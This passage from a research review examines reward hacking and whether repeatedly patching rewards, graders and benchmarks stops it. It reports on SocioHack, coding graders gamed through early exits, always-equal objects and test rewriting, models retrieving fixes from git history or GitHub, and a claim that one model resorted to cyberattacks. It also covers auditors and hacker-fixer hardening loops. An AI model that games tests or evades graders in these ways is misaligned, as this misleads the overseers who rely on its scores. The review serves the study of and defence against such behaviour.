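Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a policy can mix its actions in any proportion, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true objective does or give them all the same score. (The only exception is a true objective that values all policies equally.)

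A policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so policies can be drawn as points in a space where the proxy rises in one direction and the true objective in another. If the directions differ even slightly, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true objective, and a policy that can vary freely can take it. This is true even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, because small steps in every direction are still possible among them.

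The result changes if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. The proof constructs one by gradually changing the true objective's weights until two policies that it ranked differently first tie. The resulting proxy no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it does not reverse the order of any pair. However, a designer who does not know the true objective cannot tell when to stop changing the weights.

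Unless a patch makes the proxy exactly right, a system that can vary its behaviour continuously will always have some way to gain on the proxy at the expense of the true objective. Patching therefore can't converge by removing every such opportunity, though the system may never find or use those that remain. The definition of hackability treats trivial and disastrous disagreements alike. It also counts a proxy as hackable if it doesn't reward a wonderful behaviour that training will never reach, such as a dishwashing agent solving climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that behaviour should count as gaming only if the true objective falls below some threshold.

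Small errors in a proxy can still do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that receives a large reward at its goal, then must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can receive the reward again. Suppose the reward is 100 and each round trip takes 50 steps, for an average of 2 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 per step for waiting at a place that is only a means to the goal, the agent will wait there forever. A patch that cut this reward from 20 to 5 would remove most of the error, but the agent would still wait there.

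### Changing the proxy during optimisation

In the multitask model, effort shifts away from attributes that nobody measures. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how far this shift can go when a machine keeps optimising, and whether a person can prevent it by changing the proxy along the way.

In their example, a system recommends content to users. The true objective is the sum of four attributes its designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table follows the system from an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

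| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement start out low. Past the best state, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in revenue and engagement.

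The loss is limited here because the neglected attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true objective can fall below any level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, as happens when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough to cause that loss. The result holds for any fixed proxy that leaves something out, whatever algorithm optimises it.

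They then let a person replace the proxy or switch the machine off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions this is no help, because the machine might destroy a great deal of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue before the person can react. The only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But they prove that updating the proxy does produce steady improvement under three conditions:

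- The machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to in order to raise the ones in the proxy.
- At each update, the person puts into the proxy the attributes that currently matter most, measured by how much value each adds for the resources it uses.
- The machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates.

In the example, an attribute's importance in this sense is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the original proxy is the right one. At the best state, it is 0.1 for all four, and the person should stop the machine.

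Improvement can also stall early. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity all stand at 3 and well-being at 8.54, for a total of only 17.54. The three attributes at 3 tie for most important, and a proxy limited to two attributes cannot include them all, so the guarantee no longer applies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can prove convergence to the best state only if the machine also leaves every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. The person then repeatedly pairs the most important attribute with the least important one in the proxy, so that the machine trades one against the other. They acknowledge that it is hard to build a machine that leaves a large and partly unknown set of attributes alone.

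The model assumes that the person knows what every attribute is worth and can see its current level. It limits only how many attributes the proxy can contain. Real developers, however, often omit an attribute because they cannot measure it. In the content example, revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the developer may be unable to write the patch that the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes that the machine does not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

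### Retraining on data that respond

A corrected model can change the data used for the next correction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges risky borrowers higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. When it retrains its model on the new data, the interest rates change and the borrowers respond again.

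Suppose that 10 borrowers in every 100 would default anyway, and that each default the bank predicts causes e further defaults through higher interest rates. If the bank always adopts the latest default rate as its new estimate, then:

next estimate = 10 + e × last estimate

| Value of e | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | approaches 20 |
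| 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | rises by 10 each round |
| 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | rises faster each round |

With e = 0.5, an estimate of 20 is stable because it produces exactly 20 defaults. Each round halves the distance to that estimate, so a distance of 20 shrinks to 10, then 5, then 2.5. With e = 1.2, the stable estimate is −50, but each round multiplies the distance to it by 1.2. In reality, the estimate would stop growing when every borrower had defaulted.

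Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version for models with many parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. β limits how fast the slope of the training loss can change as the data or the model changes. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and a larger γ means the loss rises faster as the model moves away from the single best one. For the squared error in the bank example, β equals γ, so the threshold is 1.

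Dropping any one of these assumptions can prevent convergence. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the estimate cycle between 0 and 1 forever.

Training on a repeatedly patched reward may resemble this last example more than the bank's. Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is a case of the same problem, because the policy determines which data the developer sees. If training always ends on the highest-scoring behaviour, a tiny change in the reward can make the policy jump from one exploit to a completely different one. The size of the policy's response is then not limited by the size of the change, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. Slower or more limited training after each patch would weaken the response.

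*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on a mixture of old and new data converges for a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining does. In the one-dimensional case, suppose e = −1.2, so that people respond against the prediction. Ordinary retraining from 0 gives 10, −2, 12.4, and the swings keep growing. If each estimate after the first uses the average of the last two rounds of data, the sequence is 10, 4, 1.6, 6.6, 5.1, and it settles near 4.5. The same averaging does not produce convergence when e = 1.2, because every response pushes the estimate further in the same direction.

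Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using credit records of 18,357 people. To look safer, the simulated applicants altered three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, which did not change whether they repaid. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could alter their features only slightly, but failed to converge when they could alter them a lot. A more gradual form of retraining converged even in some cases that did not meet the theorem's condition.

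A stable point need not be a good one. When the bank's estimate settles at 20, it is perfectly accurate, but the bank's own interest rates cause half of the defaults. If the goal is to have few defaults, the bank would do better to predict none, charge everyone the low rate and accept 10. A bank that only checks its accuracy would never learn this from its data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly describes a stable predictor as one that cannot be shown, from the data it produces, to be worse than another.

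Stable points can perform badly even when prediction error is all that matters. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the most accurate one if the data respond weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the largest error when the strength of the response is between half the convergence threshold and the full threshold. The condition that guarantees convergence is therefore too weak to guarantee a good result.

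### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method proposed in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automates the patch loop and checks each new policy against another policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record what it does, and what a reference policy does in the same task. The reference may come from simple rules, a few human demonstrations or an earlier system.
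3. Take pairs of recordings, one from each policy, and ask which is better.
4. Use all the answers collected so far to fit a correction, and add it to the original proxy.

The correction applies to individual transitions, meaning a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. The fitting procedure is designed to leave scores unchanged when the proxy already ranks a pair of recordings correctly, and otherwise to lower the worse recording's score before raising the better one's. This suits proxies that overrate a few exploits but are otherwise informative.

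Suppose a system makes a single choice among four actions, and the reference policy always chooses C:

| Action | Original proxy | Proxy after one repair | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | below 5 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| C (reference) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Training first chooses A. A comparison shows that A is worse than C, so the correction lowers A's score. Training then chooses B, which is better than C and so needs no correction. The policy stays at B because neither policy ever tries D, which is better still. If the original proxy had ranked D second, the same single comparison would have led to D, the best action.

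The method's main guarantee against gaming, Theorem 4.3, covers exactly this situation. It applies to any round in which the best policy for the repaired reward is the same as in the round before. That policy then performs at least as well on the true objective as the reference policy. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Every comparison is correct. The preferred recording is always the one with less regret, meaning that its actions sacrifice less value compared with the best possible choices under the true objective.
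- The recordings cover everything that either policy can do, and somebody compares every possible pair.
- The repaired reward agrees with every comparison, and the pressure to leave the original proxy alone fades over time.
- Training finds the best policy for each repaired reward.

Because the policy has not changed, the previous round already compared all of the policy's possible recordings with all of the reference policy's. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so under that reward none of its recordings can rank below a recording of the reference policy. The repaired reward agrees with the comparisons, and the comparisons are correct, so none of the policy's recordings can rank below a recording of the reference policy under the true objective either.

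The theorem shows that the repaired reward is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only for two policies, the trained one and the reference. It does not prove convergence, because the policy might never stop changing. The final policy also need not be the best one, as the example with D shows.

The paper also proves a bound on regret, the total shortfall from the best policy, but for a different version of the method. This version compares other pairs of policies whenever comparing the trained policy with the reference would reveal too little. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so running a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. The comparisons can be noisy, provided the errors follow an assumed pattern.

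The researchers tested this version in three tiny random environments with 729 possible policies each, and the shortfall grew more slowly than the bound. But they had to assume much less uncertainty than the theorem requires, because otherwise the method would never have ruled out any policy. They could not use the method in their larger experiments because finding the most informative pairs was intractable there.

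### Tests in four environments

For the main experiments, they used the version without extra exploration, in four simulated tasks with known exploits:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Low spending at the expense of health |
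| Controlling vehicles that join a motorway | Rewards the average speed of all vehicles | Vehicles block the slip road so that others cannot join |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler |

In all four, the repaired reward produced a policy that outperformed the reference. By the end of the experiments, the method also matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. Several alternatives improved and then got worse as they received more comparisons, because a small change in the reward could cause a large change in the policy.

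The reference policy matters, as one alternative method shows. This method also corrected the proxy, but it compared only recordings from the policy it was repairing. In the tomato task, all of these recordings led towards the sprinkler, so the comparisons rewarded watering the few tomatoes on the way and the agent never learned about the rest. The reference policy does not have to be good. A randomly initialised one worked about as well, presumably because it added different behaviour to the comparisons.

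The tests favoured the method in that a program with access to the true objective made all the comparisons. However, its labels did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because they included random errors and compared total reward instead of regret. Each round also used many labels, from 361 in the tomato and traffic tasks to 6,241 in the pandemic task. In the tomato task, performance fell when the researchers increased the noise enough that a pair previously labelled correctly 90 percent of the time was labelled correctly only 75 percent of the time. The method also failed in that task when they replaced the proxy with a random, uninformative one.

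The researchers then trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repairs. Performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The repaired insulin reward was good enough for the amount of optimisation used during the repairs, but not for much more. The researchers recommend training a new policy for only as long as the policies used in the repair.

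### What the guarantees have in common

Each positive result depends on some trustworthy comparison with the true objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, the person knows which attributes matter most, and Preference-Based Reward Repair needs correct pairwise judgements. The bank has correct data on defaults, which is enough to make its estimate stable but not to show that its policy is good.

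The response to each correction must also be limited. The threshold for retraining sets this limit explicitly, as does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's requirement that the machine move slowly. Theorem 4.3 applies only once the policy has stopped responding, so it avoids the issue but doesn't show how to reach that point.

Finally, the corrections must cover what the policy can do. A finite list of policies makes a useful unhackable proxy possible, and Theorem 4.3 requires every recording that either policy could produce. For a language model that writes long answers, nobody can collect more than a tiny fraction of the possible recordings. An overseer with a sample might still estimate average performance well, but could easily miss a rare exploit that further training would make common.

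Developers can make the last two conditions easier to meet by penalising a policy for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty limits both the policy's response to a patch and the range of behaviour that the overseer has to check. However, a strong penalty also keeps the policy's performance close to the reference's. In the four tasks, the reference policies were weak, and policies trained on the original proxy with such a penalty did worse than those trained on the repaired reward.

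## What happens in experiments that patch a reward again and again?

A language model that writes free text for an imperfect grader seldom meets the conditions of the convergence proofs. In several 2026 experiments that repeatedly patched the reward in such cases, the results depended heavily on whether a patch only forbade an exploit or changed the grader so that it no longer rewarded it.

### New rules in a simulated society

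The simulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* treat laws and regulations as reward functions. The researchers built 72 rule systems, a collection they call SocioHack. Of these, 32 reproduce real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds. Each round of training has four steps:

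1. A language model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all the patches so far, and writes six plans.
2. A second model, the simulator, translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their effects from fixed rules, and calculates a score.
3. The training algorithm reinforces the plans with the highest rewards.
4. For each successful exploit, the second model writes a new rule against it, which joins the list of patches.

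A plan that breaks a patch gets no points. Any other plan gets up to 1 point for its rank among the six, plus 1 point if it beats the best score so far or 0.5 points if it doesn't.

One system rewards an air traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The model learned to recommend a ticket to a more distant city with a stop at the real destination, where the traveller gets off. It advised taking only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to the final stop, and leaving frequent flyer accounts off the booking so that the airline would not notice.

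Over ten rounds, the trained model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that the real authorities later closed. The same model found only 43 percent when it saw a growing list of patches but received no training.

The researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five of the 72 systems:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches added | Step with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
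| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

New loopholes kept appearing long after scores had peaked, though in the drug patent and credit card systems, later plans kept the old mechanism and only reworded it to fit the patches. SocioHack tests repeated bans rather than repeated improvements to the measure, because each patch adds a written rule and a compliance check but leaves the simulator's scoring unchanged. The result of an exploit still earns the same score, so the model still has an incentive to find another permitted way to reach it.

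Heavier penalties did not help much either. The scoring criteria deduct points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points for a suspended social media account. The researchers multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20 in all 32 historical systems. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of loopholes found stayed roughly the same. A plan that avoids detection incurs no penalty, however large the deduction. The reward also depends on a plan's rank, so if a plan already ranks last, its reward does not fall further when its score becomes twenty times worse.

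Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour had almost no effect in the three systems where the researchers tried it. The share of loopholes found was between 0.67 and 0.73 with this penalty and 0.70 without it. Making the model's plans less varied reduced the share to 0.57 at best.

The design probably overstates how long a model would keep searching in other settings. Repeating a good plan earns at most 1.5 points, while a new record can earn 2, so the reward encourages continued search. Ordinary training usually gives a good answer the same reward each time. A single model, Gemini 3 Flash, also wrote the patches, simulated society and judged which loopholes matched the real ones. People agreed with 93 of 100 of its judgements about matches and accepted about 90 percent of its interpretations of plans, but these checks did not cover the quality of its patches, and a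 better rule-writer might have closed more of the mechanisms.

Some of the patches matched real reforms. In the drug patent system, the earliest patches closed a loophole that had let manufacturers repeatedly delay generic competitors, as Congress did in 2003. The next ones restricted payments to competitors for staying out of the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013. Later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. These reforms may have been in the model's training data, so the match does not prove that the model derived them independently.

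There is also some weak evidence that the patches were starting to work. In the last round, the pass rate was zero in four of the five long runs and one plan in six (17 percent) in the fifth. But a single round of six plans is too small a sample to show that the loopholes had run out.

### Closing two exploits out of three

A patch to the grader can make an exploit worthless, no matter how the model describes it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tested such patches on a model learning to solve programming problems. Its reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. A complete set of tests measured the true objective but did not affect the reward.

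The score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. A solution counted as gaming if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones. The gaming rate reached 0.25 at about step 164 and later levelled off near 0.65.

At about step 180, when the rate was 0.40, they copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward:

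| Reward after step 180 | Gaming rate |
|---|---|
| Only the equality exploit still works | 0.61 from that exploit after 60 steps |
| Only the configuration exploit still works | 0.54 from that exploit after 60 steps |
| Only the early exit still works | 0.49 from that exploit after 60 steps |
| Complete tests | 0.06 after 20 steps, later 0.03 |
| Random numbers | 0.04 to 0.07 |

In each of the first three copies, the remaining exploit accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all gaming. Total gaming was therefore between about 0.54 and 0.72, higher than before the patches and close to the level the unpatched model eventually reached. Closing two of the three exploits had mainly changed which one the model used.

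The researchers trained another copy of the model on a grader with all three exploits closed. This is the most direct test of whether patching a complete list of exploits works, but they discuss only this copy's knowledge of exploits, not how often it gamed the tests.

They measured this knowledge by showing the model a fixed set of gaming examples and asking whether each solution was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. At step 180, the model answered all three questions well for 74 percent of the examples. That share hardly changed during training on the complete tests, although gaming almost disappeared.

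After 80 steps on the complete tests, the researchers brought back the flawed ones. Gaming reached 0.25 again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who stops using an expensive but accurate check may therefore see old exploits return much faster than they first appeared.

Even an honest code reviewer needs to recognise a solution that passes unfairly, so good answers to the questions do not by themselves show a tendency to game. The quick return of gaming is better evidence that the training had a lasting effect. But this evidence comes from one model with three known exploits, and longer training on the complete tests might have weakened the effect.

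### Gaming that stops without a patch

Gaming can also fade and return without any change to the reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small language models rewrite the function that tested their code, though the instructions never mentioned that they could. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and code that passed every test earned another 3.

In roughly the first ten steps, the models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own programs failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, but most were too hard for them. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that cannot fail. Both models followed this pattern in five runs with different random starting points. After training, they gamed 99.9 and 78.9 percent of test problems when they were still allowed to rewrite the tests.

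A developer who had added an ineffective patch around step 10 would have seen gaming decline soon afterwards and could easily have credited the patch. To tell a temporary decline from convergence, a developer needs to train well past the point where gaming fades, or compare the run with an unpatched one.

Whether the models went back to gaming depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them and never went back to gaming, but the other solved fewer and did go back. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner gaming returned. So a patch should last longer if the system can already do the task well enough to earn a steady reward.

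The researchers then reduced the reward whenever a model's internal activity resembled the activity produced by sentences about taking shortcuts. This lowered the gaming rates to 24.9 and 15.1 percent. They acknowledge that removing permission to edit the tests would normally be simpler.

### Training an auditor against a gaming model

Developers can search for exploits before they appear in training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two systems against each other. A "hacker" model earned reward for answers that both scored highly on a fixed reward model and got past an auditor. The auditor used the reward model's internal activity to distinguish the hacker's exploits from answers people had preferred. It trained on a mixture of new exploits and old ones it had once missed, so that it would not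 forget earlier exploits.

The researchers then stopped updating the auditor and used it in the ordinary training of a new model. The auditor cut the reward for answers that looked like exploits, while other answers kept most of their reward. The researchers compared this method with a simpler repair, retraining the reward model once on the hacker's answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees.

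| Training | Gaming in coding (%) | Sycophancy (%) | Coding problems solved at first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 34.1 | 31.6 |
| Original reward model | 56.9 | 67.6 | 37.1 |
| Reward model retrained once | 32.3 | 43.1 | 36.8 |
| Original reward model with auditor | 18.4 | 36.4 | 38.4 |

The auditor reduced gaming more than the single repair did, and the model solved slightly more problems. The researchers argue that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, while the auditor checks every answer. But the auditor was also fixed during the final training, so a policy could in principle get around it too. The auditor also had direct access to the reward model's internal activity, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of repeated rounds.

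In the coding task, the auditor missed about 5 percent of exploits. Missed exploits keep most of their reward, and longer training could make them more common. An auditor also works best on the kind of gaming it was trained on. In another comparison, an auditor trained on sycophancy reduced coding exploits only from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while one trained on coding reduced them to 19.6 percent. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-time repair with a similar limitation, since it needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of gaming that somebody has already recognised.

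### Benchmarks repaired in rounds

Repeated patching has come closest to converging when applied to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the patching with three AI agents. A hacker tries to pass the tests without doing the task, and a fixer changes the tests to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stands only if the solver passes. The loop runs for up to ten rounds but stops early if the hacker fails three times in one round.

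A single task can need several rounds of patching. In one task, agents had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process, and others replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected answers. A patch against any one of these exploits would not block the other two.

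The loop worked far better on one benchmark than on the other. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. In Terminal Bench, they carry out varied tasks on a computer's command line. The researchers tested the repaired graders with a stronger model than the one that had repaired them:

| Benchmark and attack | Success before repair (%) | Success after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
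| KernelBench, attacker gets no hints | 76 | 0 |
| KernelBench, attacker gets published exploits | 62 | 0 |
| Terminal Bench, attacker gets no hints | 39 | 17 |
| Terminal Bench, attacker gets published exploits | 50 | 39 |

The KernelBench tasks share one grader, which checks a program's output against a reference and measures its speed. A patch for one task therefore protects the others, and the final grader for the first task contained code that the fixer had written for 13 other tasks. Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, so many exploits need separate patches. KernelBench also has a nearly exact criterion of success, and according to the argument about unblocked strategies, patching can end under that condition.

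The zero for KernelBench comes from attacks on only one task, chosen because all the tasks use the same grader. To save time, the researchers also checked the KernelBench patches with a fixed reference solution instead of an AI solver. As a result, the fixer blocked a legitimate programming tool along with the exploits. A grader can therefore become harder to game partly by rejecting some honest work.

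A follow-up, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved each grader into a separate environment and copied only the agent's output there. An agent could then no longer tamper with the grader directly. The researchers compared repeated repair with one large repair based on up to 15 successful attacks. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as a percentage of attempts:

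| State of the grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate environment only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| One large repair, no safeguards for honest work | 83.0 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 |
| One large repair, with safeguards | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| Repeated repair, with safeguards | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

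Repeated repair gave the best protection against every kind of attack. Without safeguards, the single repair came closer to matching it, but also rejected many more honest solutions. Separating the grader defeated most of the published exploits but barely slowed an attacker who could read the grader's code, because that attacker could target weaknesses in the tests. In one task, the separate environment still accepted a whole folder from the agent, so the agent could replace the real tests with fake ones. A later round limited the transfer to the one file the agent was supposed to change.

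Attacks by a model with the grader's code became less successful at every stage measured, but they still worked 63.1 percent of the time at the end. An attacker without that code is more realistic in many settings, and by this measure the repairs came much closer to converging. Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could originally game 295 tasks without hints. After repair, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. Three failures are weak evidence that any single task is fixed, since an exploit that works one time in ten would fail in all three attempts 73 percent of the time.

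The audit in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* also found that how well patching works depends on the benchmark's basic design. Three rounds of patching and renewed attacks removed most gaming from four of the better-designed benchmarks, and left at least one of them with no exploits that the auditing tool could find. The benchmarks that stayed secure kept the agent well isolated from the grader and used fixed rules to score clearly structured answers. The tool could easily get around the patches when the agent and the grader ran in the same process.

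These repairs were tested against models instructed to cheat, but no model was trained on the repaired graders. Training may be a harder test because the model makes many more attempts and any exploit that works is reinforced, even if it is rare at first.

### When a search runs dry

In the ice hockey experiment, Fuchs and colleagues continued one series for 30 runs, which took 48 hours. They counted a new strategy only if it scored in at least 10 percent of attempts. Sixteen of the first 19 runs produced one, compared with three of the last 11. The series appeared to converge, though the researchers had only withdrawn the reward for known strategies and had not changed the goalie. Repairing the goalie could have created new weaknesses.

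The decline was also partly inevitable, because every new strategy had to differ from the earlier ones and a rink allows only a limited number. Some late runs may have got stuck, since each of two series with different random starting points found a strategy that the other missed. For the same reason, the researchers warn developers not to assume that a repair has worked because a second search no longer finds the exploit.

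Even withdrawing the reward did not always work. One agent learned to shoot from two places, and about a third of its shots were taken from outside the two-metre circle where later agents would earn nothing. Other agents scored without shooting, and the software at first failed to record this because it logged a strategy only when the agent took a shot.

### Estimating how many exploits remain

Two searches can give a rough estimate of how many exploits neither has found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose one search finds 20 exploits and an independent search finds 15, with 10 in common. The second search found half of the exploits that the first had found. If it also found half of all exploits, its 15 imply a total of 30:

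estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the searches found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different exploits, so about five remain unknown.

The method assumes that every exploit is equally easy for a given search to find. In practice, two searches tend to find the same obvious exploits and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose there are really 60 exploits, 20 easy and 40 hard, and that each search has an 80 percent chance of finding any easy one but only a 10 percent chance of finding any hard one:

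| | Easy exploits | Hard exploits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Expected finds in each search | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Expected finds in common | 12.8 | 0.4 | 13.2 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 / 13.2, or about 30, which is half the true number. The large overlap among easy exploits makes the searches look more thorough than they are. If both searches rely on a grader that cannot detect a certain kind of gaming, the estimate leaves out every exploit of that kind.

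The estimate can also be too high if the two searches specialise in different kinds of exploits, because they then overlap less. It also depends on what counts as the same exploit. If a developer treats two wordings of one loophole as different, and so recognises only 5 of the 10 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 30 to 60. Counting by mechanism avoids this, but someone must then work out how each exploit operates.

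The two searches are less likely to miss the same exploits if they use different methods, such as human testers and a trained agent. Even then, the estimate applies only to the current grader and to searches of similar strength. A patch can remove several exploits or create new ones, so developers need to repeat both searches after each major change.

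## Has patching reduced gaming in real AI training?

AI companies patch rewards while training models for release, and some publish the results. The best documented case is a leak in programming tasks that several developers closed separately.

### A leak in the project history

Developers often build training tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed. They copy a project from the code-hosting site GitHub, restore it to its state before the fix, and ask the model to repair the bug. The model earns a reward when its code passes tests that the old code fails. But the copy may still contain later commits (saved changes), including the real fix. A model that lists the project's full history can find that fix and copy it.

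Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the simplest patch, which removes later commits so that the model can't copy the bug fix from them. The developers trained another model, Qwen3-32B, on uncleaned copies of the code and counted keywords that suggested it was looking at later commits. They then cleaned their own training tasks using the method adopted by SWE-bench, a widely used bug-fixing benchmark, and say that repeated checks found no gaming in their model. If those checks relied on the same keywords, they would have missed any other way of getting the fix.

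The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes gaming that moved after a patch. To stop the model from copying the published fix, the team had removed later commits from the training tasks, along with the branches, tags and remote links that could lead to them. In the later stages of training, the model began to get the fix from outside by reconnecting its copy of the project to GitHub, downloading the project again, or fetching the history with general download tools.

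The model needed network access to install software and read documentation, so the team left it on and blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget". It also told the model that the action was prohibited. After improving this rule, the team inspected records of the model's work by hand and concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated gaming.

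The report plots scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, during training with and without the blocker. With the blocker, the average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to work for longer. The model trained without it learned the new download routes as it became more capable. Because that model can score well by downloading a fix, the curves cannot show how much gaming the blocker removed, and the evidence that the blocker worked is the manual inspection.

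The rule could also miss a copy of the project on another website. Rogero describes models that looked for leaked answers on the web, on GitHub, and on third-party sites, and in one case resorted to cyberattacks. These examples come from different models and companies, so they don't show one system escalating after each patch. But they make it plausible that more patches would be needed after blocking GitHub links.

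Each new set of tasks can reopen the leak. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested frontier coding models on 20 tasks from projects including the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg. The project copies still contained branches with later commits, which the models read.

### A monitor with a growing list

A later paper by the Qwen team, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), measures what a model does after developers have closed the obvious leaks. The team had removed later commits and had also disabled the network for tasks that did not need it. An automated review then classified the behaviour of a model called Qwen-Turbo:

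| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Attempts that passed the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 60.0 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Tampering with the test software | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |

The model still searched the history in a fifth of its attempts, although those attempts passed slightly less often than average. It retrieved a ready-made solution much less often, but those attempts had a pass rate 12 points above average. This suggests that the patches had made the old exploits less effective, while a less common one still worked. However, these are only correlations, and if the model searched the history mainly when it was stuck, the low pass rate would understate how much searching helped.

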